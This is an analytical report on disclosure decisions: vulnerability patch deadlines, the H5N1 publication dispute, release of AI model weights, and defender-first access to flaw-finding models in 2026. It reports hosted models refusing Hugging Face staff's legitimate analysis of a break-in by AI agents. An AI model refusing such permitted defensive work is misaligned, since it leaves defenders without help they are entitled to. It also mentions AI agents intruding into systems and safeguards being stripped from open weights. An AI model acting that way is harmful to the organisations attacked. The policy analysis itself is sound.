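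AI also helps the vendor. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. A well-staffed vendor can apparently keep up, at least when it gets the model early. But a vendor also has to test its patches and wait for users to install them, which attackers don't have to do.

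In the deadline example, if AI makes users' expected losses from a secret flaw rise three times as fast, the best day to patch moves from day 100 to day 50. The vendor still won't patch before day 60, so the best deadline is 60 days. If AI also halves what the vendor saves by waiting, the vendor will meet shorter deadlines, and the best deadline falls to about 29 days. The 90-day norm would then be much too long, though a vendor whose testing AI did not speed up would still need more than 29 days.

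Landolt and colleagues still described a 90-day disclosure deadline as the norm in 2026. They propose that AI developers give new models to defenders before releasing them to the public, without changing the deadline.

The third condition seems to have weakened most. Landolt and colleagues cite work showing that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. They also cite tests in which leading models exploited most of the publicly known flaws they were given. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. A simulation is weak evidence of how often real attacks succeed, but this result suggests that attackers will need less skill once they know about a flaw.

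A shorter deadline doesn't solve this problem, because the danger begins when the vendor releases the patch. Suppose users in the example install it at a steady rate over 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to turn the patch into an attack, a third of users are still exposed when attacks begin, and users lose about $93,000 before everyone is protected. If attackers need only a few hours, the loss is about $840,000. That is nearly as much as the total cost under the best deadline in the earlier case, where everyone installed the patch at once. Keeping the technical details secret for another month helps little if attackers can learn what they need from the patch.

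Faster installation would help much more. If all users installed the patch within three days, the loss would fall to about $84,000 even if attacks began immediately. Rescorla recommended wider use of automatic patching in 2004 for a similar reason. Automatic patching is harder where an update can interrupt something important, and those users may reasonably want to test a patch first.

By making it easier to search for flaws, AI also strengthens the case for disclosing them at all. In Canann's model, disclosure is harmful when it gives attackers a flaw they would not have looked for, which is less likely when AI makes searching easier. AI also raises the probability of rediscovery, which is part of Rescorla's condition. A finder who might once have had good reason to tell nobody now has more reason to tell the vendor, and to give the vendor less time before publishing.

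## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 and the problem of many holders

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the vendor, who can write a patch, but a biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous has no equivalent vendor to tell. A vaccine also takes much longer to produce than a software update. Several people, including co-authors, journal editors and sometimes members of a rival laboratory, often know about such a finding before anyone decides whether to publish it. If any one of them releases the details, the others can no longer keep the finding secret.

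### How the two papers came to be published

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. In 2011, two teams reported that they had modified it to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. The US government funded both. Lewis, Millett and colleagues recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

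The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, to review the papers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, publicly funded results had never before been withheld after submission because they could be misused. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board also had no legal power to stop publication.

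In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board would accept publication only if the authors removed the information needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that authorised researchers would still get the full details. In January 2012 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted a year.

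After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, which included more detail about how easily the viruses spread, and the board reversed its advice. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, it did so because it now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and because it had found no workable way to redact the papers. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency willing to take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and Fouchier's followed in *Science*.

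The second reason matters because the board had originally wanted to give the details only to some users. It had no way to do that, so it had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. Redaction would also have kept the details from the people who monitor wild bird flu for dangerous mutations.

Researchers also disputed the facts behind the board's judgement. By January 2012, doctors had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1, 340 of them fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the virologist Peter Palese called the resulting death rate too high because it left out mild infections, while other researchers defended a range of 30% to 80%. The leaders of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, argued in the Washington Post that it was "a flu risk worth taking". The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson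 (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand. Well-informed people could reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish.

### The most optimistic holder decides

If such people can each publish alone, the finding is likely to come out even when most of them think it should not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

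In their model, publication has a true value V to society as a whole, which nobody knows. Each of N holders makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. One publication is enough to make the finding public. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the probability that someone publishes is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose publication is worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With five holders, the probability that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

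All ten may be unbiased and care only about the common good. Their average estimate is probably close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. Other physicists may have noticed the same thing and kept quiet. Rotblat later believed he had overestimated the German threat.

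A partially altruistic holder also has less reason to stay silent when many others have the same finding. Scientists gain from publishing, and as Lewis and colleagues note, universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists withhold. Suppose a holder knows that publication is worth −1 to society but would personally gain 0.2 from it. A sole holder stays silent if α is above 0.2. If four others also have the finding and act on their own estimates, there is only a 50% chance that they all stay silent, so the holder's silence is half as useful and α has to be above 0.4. With nine others, α has to be above about 0.95.

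The bird flu dispute isn't a clear example of the curse. Fouchier decided on his own to speak in Malta, but both teams and both journals then held their papers back for months while others argued about them. Publication followed a collective judgement, reached in roughly the way Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

### Ways to make a joint decision

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which holders who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group no longer publishes too often. For a group of five holders, the table compares several ways to do this.

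| How five holders decide | Chance of publication if it is worth −1 | Chance of publication if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| One holder, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate is above 1.14 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 1% | 99% |
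| Each can veto publication | Nearly 0% | 42% |

Sharing estimates gives the best results in the table, but it can be dangerous in practice. Holders may not know who the others are, and a laboratory that contacts others to find out has to reveal something about its finding. If it explains the result to nine other laboratories and all ten then act independently, the chance of a mistaken publication rises from 16% to 82%. People may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

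A holder can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only when nobody else publishes, so it should estimate the finding's value assuming that all the others have judged it harmful. This raises the threshold for publishing. In an example where the true value is equally likely to be positive or negative, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two holders, 1 for four and about 1.14 for five. The holder has to know roughly how many others there are, which is often impossible. If five holders each believe that there are only two in total, they use 0.54 and publish by mistake 27% of the time.

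A vote requires the holders to find each other and accept the result, and it is not obvious who should take part. A vote among those who could publish may lean towards publication, because people who thought the research was a bad idea never did it. It also leaves out the public, who would bear most of the harm. If one laboratory intends to publish regardless of the outcome, the others may reasonably refuse to let it vote.

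If a vote is impractical, a holder can guess how one would turn out. Holders may overestimate how many others share their views, but Bostrom and colleagues expect such guesses to reduce the problem somewhat, as long as the most optimistic holders realise they are unusually optimistic.

Holders can instead defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers that others could misuse. National laws can also settle the matter within a country, but then the government most favourable to publication effectively decides for the world.

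### When one holder can block disclosure

The problem is reversed when disclosure needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic holder then decides. If five holders each have a veto and publication is worth +1, they all approve it only 42% of the time, even though each alone would approve it 84% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

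Both problems can arise in the same dispute. Fouchier's team could have posted its results online without asking anyone. But the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the work, and by refusing permission it could have stopped a paper that the US board and the journal were by then willing to see published. Adding more checks on publication makes it less likely that the most optimistic holder will release something harmful, but more likely that the most pessimistic one will block something that should be published. Majority voting avoids much of both problems, so it does well in both columns of the table.

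### Shared errors and silenced warnings

These calculations assume that the holders' errors are independent, but scientists who have read the same papers and rely on the same death rates probably share some mistakes. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of five holders publishes by mistake falls from 58% to 41%. The remedies also become less effective. Averaging the estimates leads to a mistaken publication 10% of the time instead of 1%. The NSABB's unanimous vote in December 2011 may have been much weaker evidence than it looked, because its members had read the same drafts and discussed them together.

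A more serious objection is that deference can suppress warnings that the public needs. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so a vote would have kept them secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people who acted alone have usually done good.

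Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes more easily than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. They argue that modern science has less protection against the curse because it rewards originality. They also suggest that a wider electorate, including people outside the government, might have voted for Ellsberg's leak.

That last reply seems right, because holders in the same institution can share a bias towards secrecy. Suppose disclosure is worth +1, but all five holders underestimate its value by 1.5 on average. They would then disclose 17% of the time by majority vote, but 84% of the time if any one of them could disclose alone. Deferring to other holders is riskiest when the secret is warning information that would embarrass them. The case for deferring is much stronger for enabling information, which nobody can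 take back once it is out.

### Who could use the finding

Biological findings often contain both kinds of information. Lewis and colleagues, who use Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, argue that the danger of a finding depends on who might misuse it and what they already know. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, since they probably know it or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery on their own. A finding is also more dangerous when it supplies the hardest missing piece of a larger project.

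In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Some scientists feared that a similar change could help smallpox, a related virus, evade its vaccine. The Australian government decided publication was safer, partly because another group might make a similar change without realising what it could create. Critics thought the paper could only help attackers, while some experts credited it with encouraging work on smallpox drugs.

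Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of other researchers who got alarming results, destroyed their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the Australian paper came from the holders who happened to judge publication worthwhile, as the model would predict. The others' silence also had a downside, because nobody else could learn from their accidents.

Too much caution can even delay the discovery that an alarm was false. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence pending a treatment. As a result, few laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and resisted existing antitoxins.

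The bird flu papers involved a harder trade-off, because secrecy protects against people who would misuse the virus, while openness helps health officials spot similar changes in nature. Lewis and colleagues favour intermediate options, such as checking who gets access to the details, which the NSABB wanted but could not arrange. They also advise scientists and funders to consider these risks before an experiment begins, because a public argument about suppressing a finished paper can draw attackers' attention to it, as Bostrom also warned.

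### The rules since 2012

The US government issued policies on oversight of such research in 2012 and 2014, added guidance on dangerous pathogens in 2017, and published a combined policy in 2024. Lewis and colleagues noted that the earlier rules applied only to certain experiments on listed organisms, so hazardous work could easily fall outside them. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced them all and dropped the list of organisms.

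The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society, including an information hazard. An independent body must review projects that might fall into this category before an agency funds them. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

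The policy is much less demanding of journals. They "should consider" setting up review procedures for papers on potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Authors have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks. Funding agencies have more leverage over authors because they can attach conditions to a grant about how information is handled. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the US health department's preparedness office, states that the government does not intend to impede publication.

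Stopping an experiment avoids the curse because nobody has a result to publish, but the funding ban covers only some of the laboratories that could produce one. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, except through rules on certain listed pathogens and toxins. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and it cannot bind foreign governments. It also allows purely computational research, unless a country or organisation "of concern" is involved.

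The ban's practical effect depends on guidance that agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue. Until NIH sets its own requirements, research it has already identified as potentially dangerous remains on hold, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. Other experts told Infection Control Today, in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. If they are right, the ban will sometimes prevent scientists from discovering a danger they would have wanted to warn people about.

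## Publishing model weights, from GPT-2 to 2026

Repeating the bird flu experiments takes a laboratory and skilled staff, but an AI model's weights are a computer file that is easy to copy. Anyone who downloads them and has enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model over the internet, where it can monitor users and cut them off.

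### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model's weights, training code and training data. It admitted that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped few would do so at first and the field would have time to discuss the risks.

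OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. Its technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that this left time between releases to study risks and benefits. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the full model. OpenAI released the full model to the public in November, about nine months after the announcement.

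By then, people had given the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

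A 95% accurate detector is of limited use when few articles are machine-written. If one article in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, then out of 10,000 articles it flags 95 machine-written ones and 495 genuine ones, so 84% of the flagged articles are genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

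The lack of visible misuse doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. Attackers may have ignored GPT-2 because they couldn't get the best version, or because it wasn't useful enough, in which case the delay protected nobody. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

Many researchers thought the delay was a mistake. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics who study language processing. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

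*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts two other criticisms. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, but argued that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, built and published their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile.

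By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. As in the unilateralist's curse, one group publishing its model was enough to end the delay, although the others' restraint shows that some coordination was possible. Later developers did not always have that much time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

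### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe examine when publishing research makes misuse more likely. As in biology, attackers gain little from knowledge that they would get anyway or can't use. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". A new idea mainly helps strong researchers who had not thought of it, code helps weaker programmers, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

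Defenders also gain little from being told something they already know or cannot use. Their gain depends too on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it spreads. Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders because patches can fix the flaws and automatic updates can distribute the patches. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only completely effective fix he knew of was to give up master keys.

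Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the master-key case, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors give limited help, because attackers can discard whatever a detector catches and use the rest. Large platforms do much of the defending, and their own AI researchers are likely to make the same discoveries even if nobody publishes them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

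That view was reasonable for models that write text or imitate voices. It applies less well to recent models that find software flaws, because vendors can patch those flaws, though sometimes too late.

Shevlane and Dafoe also tell researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead which policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a policy. If ten developers each publish because they expect the others to, they may all release something none of them wanted released. But a developer whose foreign rivals won't cooperate still has to consider what withholding its own model will achieve.

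### Who can get a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats rivals' releases as central to deciding whether to withhold a model. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. If attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, restricting the model may delay defenders more than attackers.

In his model, a developer has already built an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, training a copy on the hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries or using a rival's model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse the model only if access is easy. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who would use it for protection. The developer can choose among four policies:

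- *controlled access*, in which it hosts the model or admits only some users
- a *defender-first window*, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later
- *safeguarded open weights*, which it publishes at once with default protections against misuse
- *minimally restricted open weights*, which it publishes at once without those protections.

Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute at a random time. If its rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. If theft accounted for 0.2 of the adversaries' 0.95, preventing all theft from the developer would lengthen their average wait from 1.05 years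 to 1.33.

Immediate release gives everyone the model, so it adds the most capability for the groups least likely to have found a substitute. The table shows how much it adds for each group after one year, assuming the model is worth one unit of capability to each.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
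| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 1 |

Release therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. Commey also assumes that the model is a little more useful for attack, worth 1.10 units to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. Release then adds 0.43 to the sophisticated adversaries' capability and 0.47 to the defenders'. With these values, release adds more to the adversaries than to defenders at any date less than about seven months away.

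The long-run outcome depends on how much time each group spends with the capability. If later years count for less at a discount rate ρ, a group's discounted time is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries 2.09 discounted years with a substitute and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. The group with the higher λ always has the advantage.

These results depend on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders, which isn't always true. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release then adds 0.82 of a unit to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. A model that helps attack large technology companies might resemble this case, since those companies can build good models themselves.

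### When release beats control

To compare the policies, Commey first defines a capability gap between attackers and defenders:

gap = starting gap + q_S (once sophisticated adversaries have the model or a substitute) − (q_D + ηn) (once defenders do)

Here q_S and q_D are the model's usefulness to each side, n is how widely defenders can take part, and η is how much broad participation adds. Wider participation helps because different maintainers know different software. In the baseline, the defenders' side is worth 1.05 units with controlled access and 1.50 with open weights.

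The welfare from a policy is then

W = the sum over time of e^(−ρt) × (b − h − m) − I

where b is the benefit from access, including privacy, competition and local control, h is the expected harm from the capability gap, m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, and I is a one-time loss that reflects the developer's inability to recall published weights.

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less harm control prevents. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to the gap, there may be a rate above which release is better. Let θ be the yearly advantage of control if these adversaries never found a substitute, divided by the yearly harm they would do with the model. The threshold rate is

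λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

The next table applies this formula to safeguarded open weights, using Commey's baseline values. It assumes that a unit of capability causes as much harm when adversaries have it as it prevents when defenders have it.

| Case | θ | Threshold rate per year | Adversaries' average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.53 | 0.39 | 2.6 years |
| Irreversible loss doubled | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.6 years |
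| Opportunistic misuse doubled | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1.1 years |
| Both doubled | 0.84 | 1.81 | 7 months |
| Irreversible loss five times as large | 1.01 | None | Control is always better |

At the baseline rate of 0.95, release is better than control in the first three rows but not in the last two. In the last row, publishing would be a mistake even if sophisticated adversaries already had a substitute, because the irreversible loss outweighs the total gain to defenders and other users. The threshold falls if defenders make better use of broad access.

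The safeguards on open weights matter even though sophisticated users can remove them. In the baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, which is worth 0.38 a year. They also slow defenders' work and reduce other benefits, for a combined loss of about 0.26 a year in the simplified version. If few people were inclined to misuse the model, the safeguards would do more harm than good.

### A head start for defenders

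A defender-first window helps only if selected defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability that they succeed is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where λ_S is the sophisticated adversaries' rate. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. A three-month window then succeeds 42% of the time and a one-year window 70%, and no window can do better than 72%. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries only three months, even a one-year window would succeed just 11% of the time. A long window can therefore give defenders very little real protection, and Commey recommends tying public release to milestones such as tested patches.

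### Each policy is best somewhere

In his full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises faster as the gap widens. He calculates welfare at the baseline, then for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
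| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | 7% |

Controlled access is best in 38% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the top quarter of its range, but in only 2.5% when misuse is in the bottom quarter. The speed of sophisticated adversaries matters less. Controlled access is best in 25% of combinations when their speed is in the bottom quarter of its range and in 13% when it is in the top quarter. Safeguarded open weights do best when broad participation makes defenders much more productive, and minimally restricted weights do best when misuse is very low.

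The shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges himself. Controlled access is best in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. Someone could find plausible-looking inputs to support almost any release policy.

The value of irreversible loss is especially hard to defend because nobody knows how to measure such a loss for a model that might someday help cause a catastrophe. Commey takes the value as given, setting it at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and zero for controlled access. In the full model, raising the 0.38 to 0.73 would make controlled access better than immediate safeguarded release.

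This loss also explains why the window beats immediate release. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum. Delaying the irreversible loss that long reduces it by 0.17 after discounting, which is more than the window's entire lead of about 0.05. If the loss were equally bad whenever it happened, a window of this length would be worse than immediate release. The window's narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that giving defenders a head start works.

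Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a rival's open release could give both groups one on the same day. Suppose such releases arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year and make up part of the rate at which each group finds substitutes. Each group's average wait stays the same, but the discounted time in which only adversaries have a substitute falls from 0.45 years to 0.29. Because harm rises faster as the gap widens, assuming independence makes controlled access look worse than it should.

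He also assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. When he adds delays at the baseline, immediate safeguarded release beats the window only if defenders learn to use the weights before sophisticated adversaries do.

### How far open models lag behind

No one has measured the rates in Commey's model. The closest evidence is the lag between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its internal tests in 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The institute also estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models.

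If adversaries could use each open model as soon as it appeared, a lag of four to seven months would mean a rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year, much higher than Commey's 0.95. After a year, release would add only 0.05 to 0.18 of a unit to what sophisticated adversaries already had. Selected defenders would also have less time, and would finish first at most 53% of the time if adversaries waited five and a half months on average.

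But defenders can download the same open models, which removes much of the imbalance that worries Commey. Opportunists can download them too, although he assumes they have almost no substitute for a withheld model. On this evidence, withholding the best model for a year would keep a similar capability from opportunists for only about six months. That could still be long enough to patch important software, but the case for permanent control is much weaker than the table of capability gains suggests.

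The lag is only a rough guide to how long each group waits. The institute's longer tests covered only a handful of simulated networks, and a model that does well in them may be hard to use against real targets. Open models can also be hard to run. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. It recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors, which few small organisations or casual attackers have. By contrast, the larger of the two gpt-oss models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 runs on one.

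Defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The incident shows that restrictions can block defenders during an emergency, though it is only one case and nobody tested how much faster or better the open model was.

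Recent open releases have mostly been much quicker than GPT-2's. Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and gpt-oss all came with weights on the day they were announced, while the weights of the largest GPT-2 model took 264 days. US controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it already has. Some developers have become more selective about which weights they publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

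### Why developers publish or withhold

Commey compares welfare for society as a whole, but a private developer weighs its profit against the share χ of the harm that it takes into account, much as a partially altruistic party gives weight α to other people's welfare. In the simplified version of the baseline, safeguarded release reduces discounted harm by about 0.28, so a developer that would lose 0.2 in profit by publishing does so only if χ is above about 0.71. A company may also make the opposite mistake and publish a harmful model to undercut a competitor or establish a technical standard.

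*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyses a race in which each developer cares only about its position relative to its best rival. Opening a model brings the developer improvements and recruits from the wider community, but it also helps competitors. A developer opens its model if it gains more from the community than its best rival gains from the release.

Suppose the leader is at 100 and its rival at 80. If the leader opens its model, it gains 4 and the rival gains 8, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 16. If the rival opens its model, it gains 4 and the leader gains 1, so the gap shrinks to 17. The rival therefore publishes and the leader doesn't, even though opening the leader's model would add more to total progress. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result without a race. In its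 model, developers generally prefer to stay closed as their models improve, because a strong model earns enough from subscriptions and licences without outside improvements.

A company that cites safety for keeping its model weights closed, or democracy for publishing them, would often make the same choice for commercial reasons, so there is reason to doubt its explanation. A decision that costs the company money would be a better test of its motives, such as a market leader publishing a useful defensive model or a company that has fallen behind withholding a dangerous one.

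Xu and colleagues also consider the customers who build products on a model. In their analysis, an established developer expects a competitor to appear later. The information it publishes makes its model easier to adapt, but can also help customers switch to the competitor. If customers learn little from using the model, the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. If they learn somewhat more, it withholds some information to keep them. If they learn a great deal, their experience gives them a reason to stay, so the developer charges a low fee and publishes more, though still not everything.

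A law requiring full openness could then backfire. Switching might become so attractive that the developer would stop trying to keep its customers and raise its fee, and customers might adapt the model less than before. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". It can disappear if customers can also use what they have learned with the competitor's model, because the developer then has less chance of keeping them even without the law.

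## Giving defenders a dangerous AI model first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. Both companies told the public about the danger but let only selected defenders use the full capability. This arrangement resembles the defender-first window in Commey's model, except that both companies kept the weights private.

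### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to look for zero-days before announcing the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the search found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic had not trained the model for this work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

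Anthropic published details of some flaws that vendors had already patched. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal what the document contains, so it doesn't help attackers. Once a patch is ready, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April. Until the document is published, outsiders have to trust Anthropic or rely on independent tests.

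Mosk reports that in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that nobody was defending, it completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

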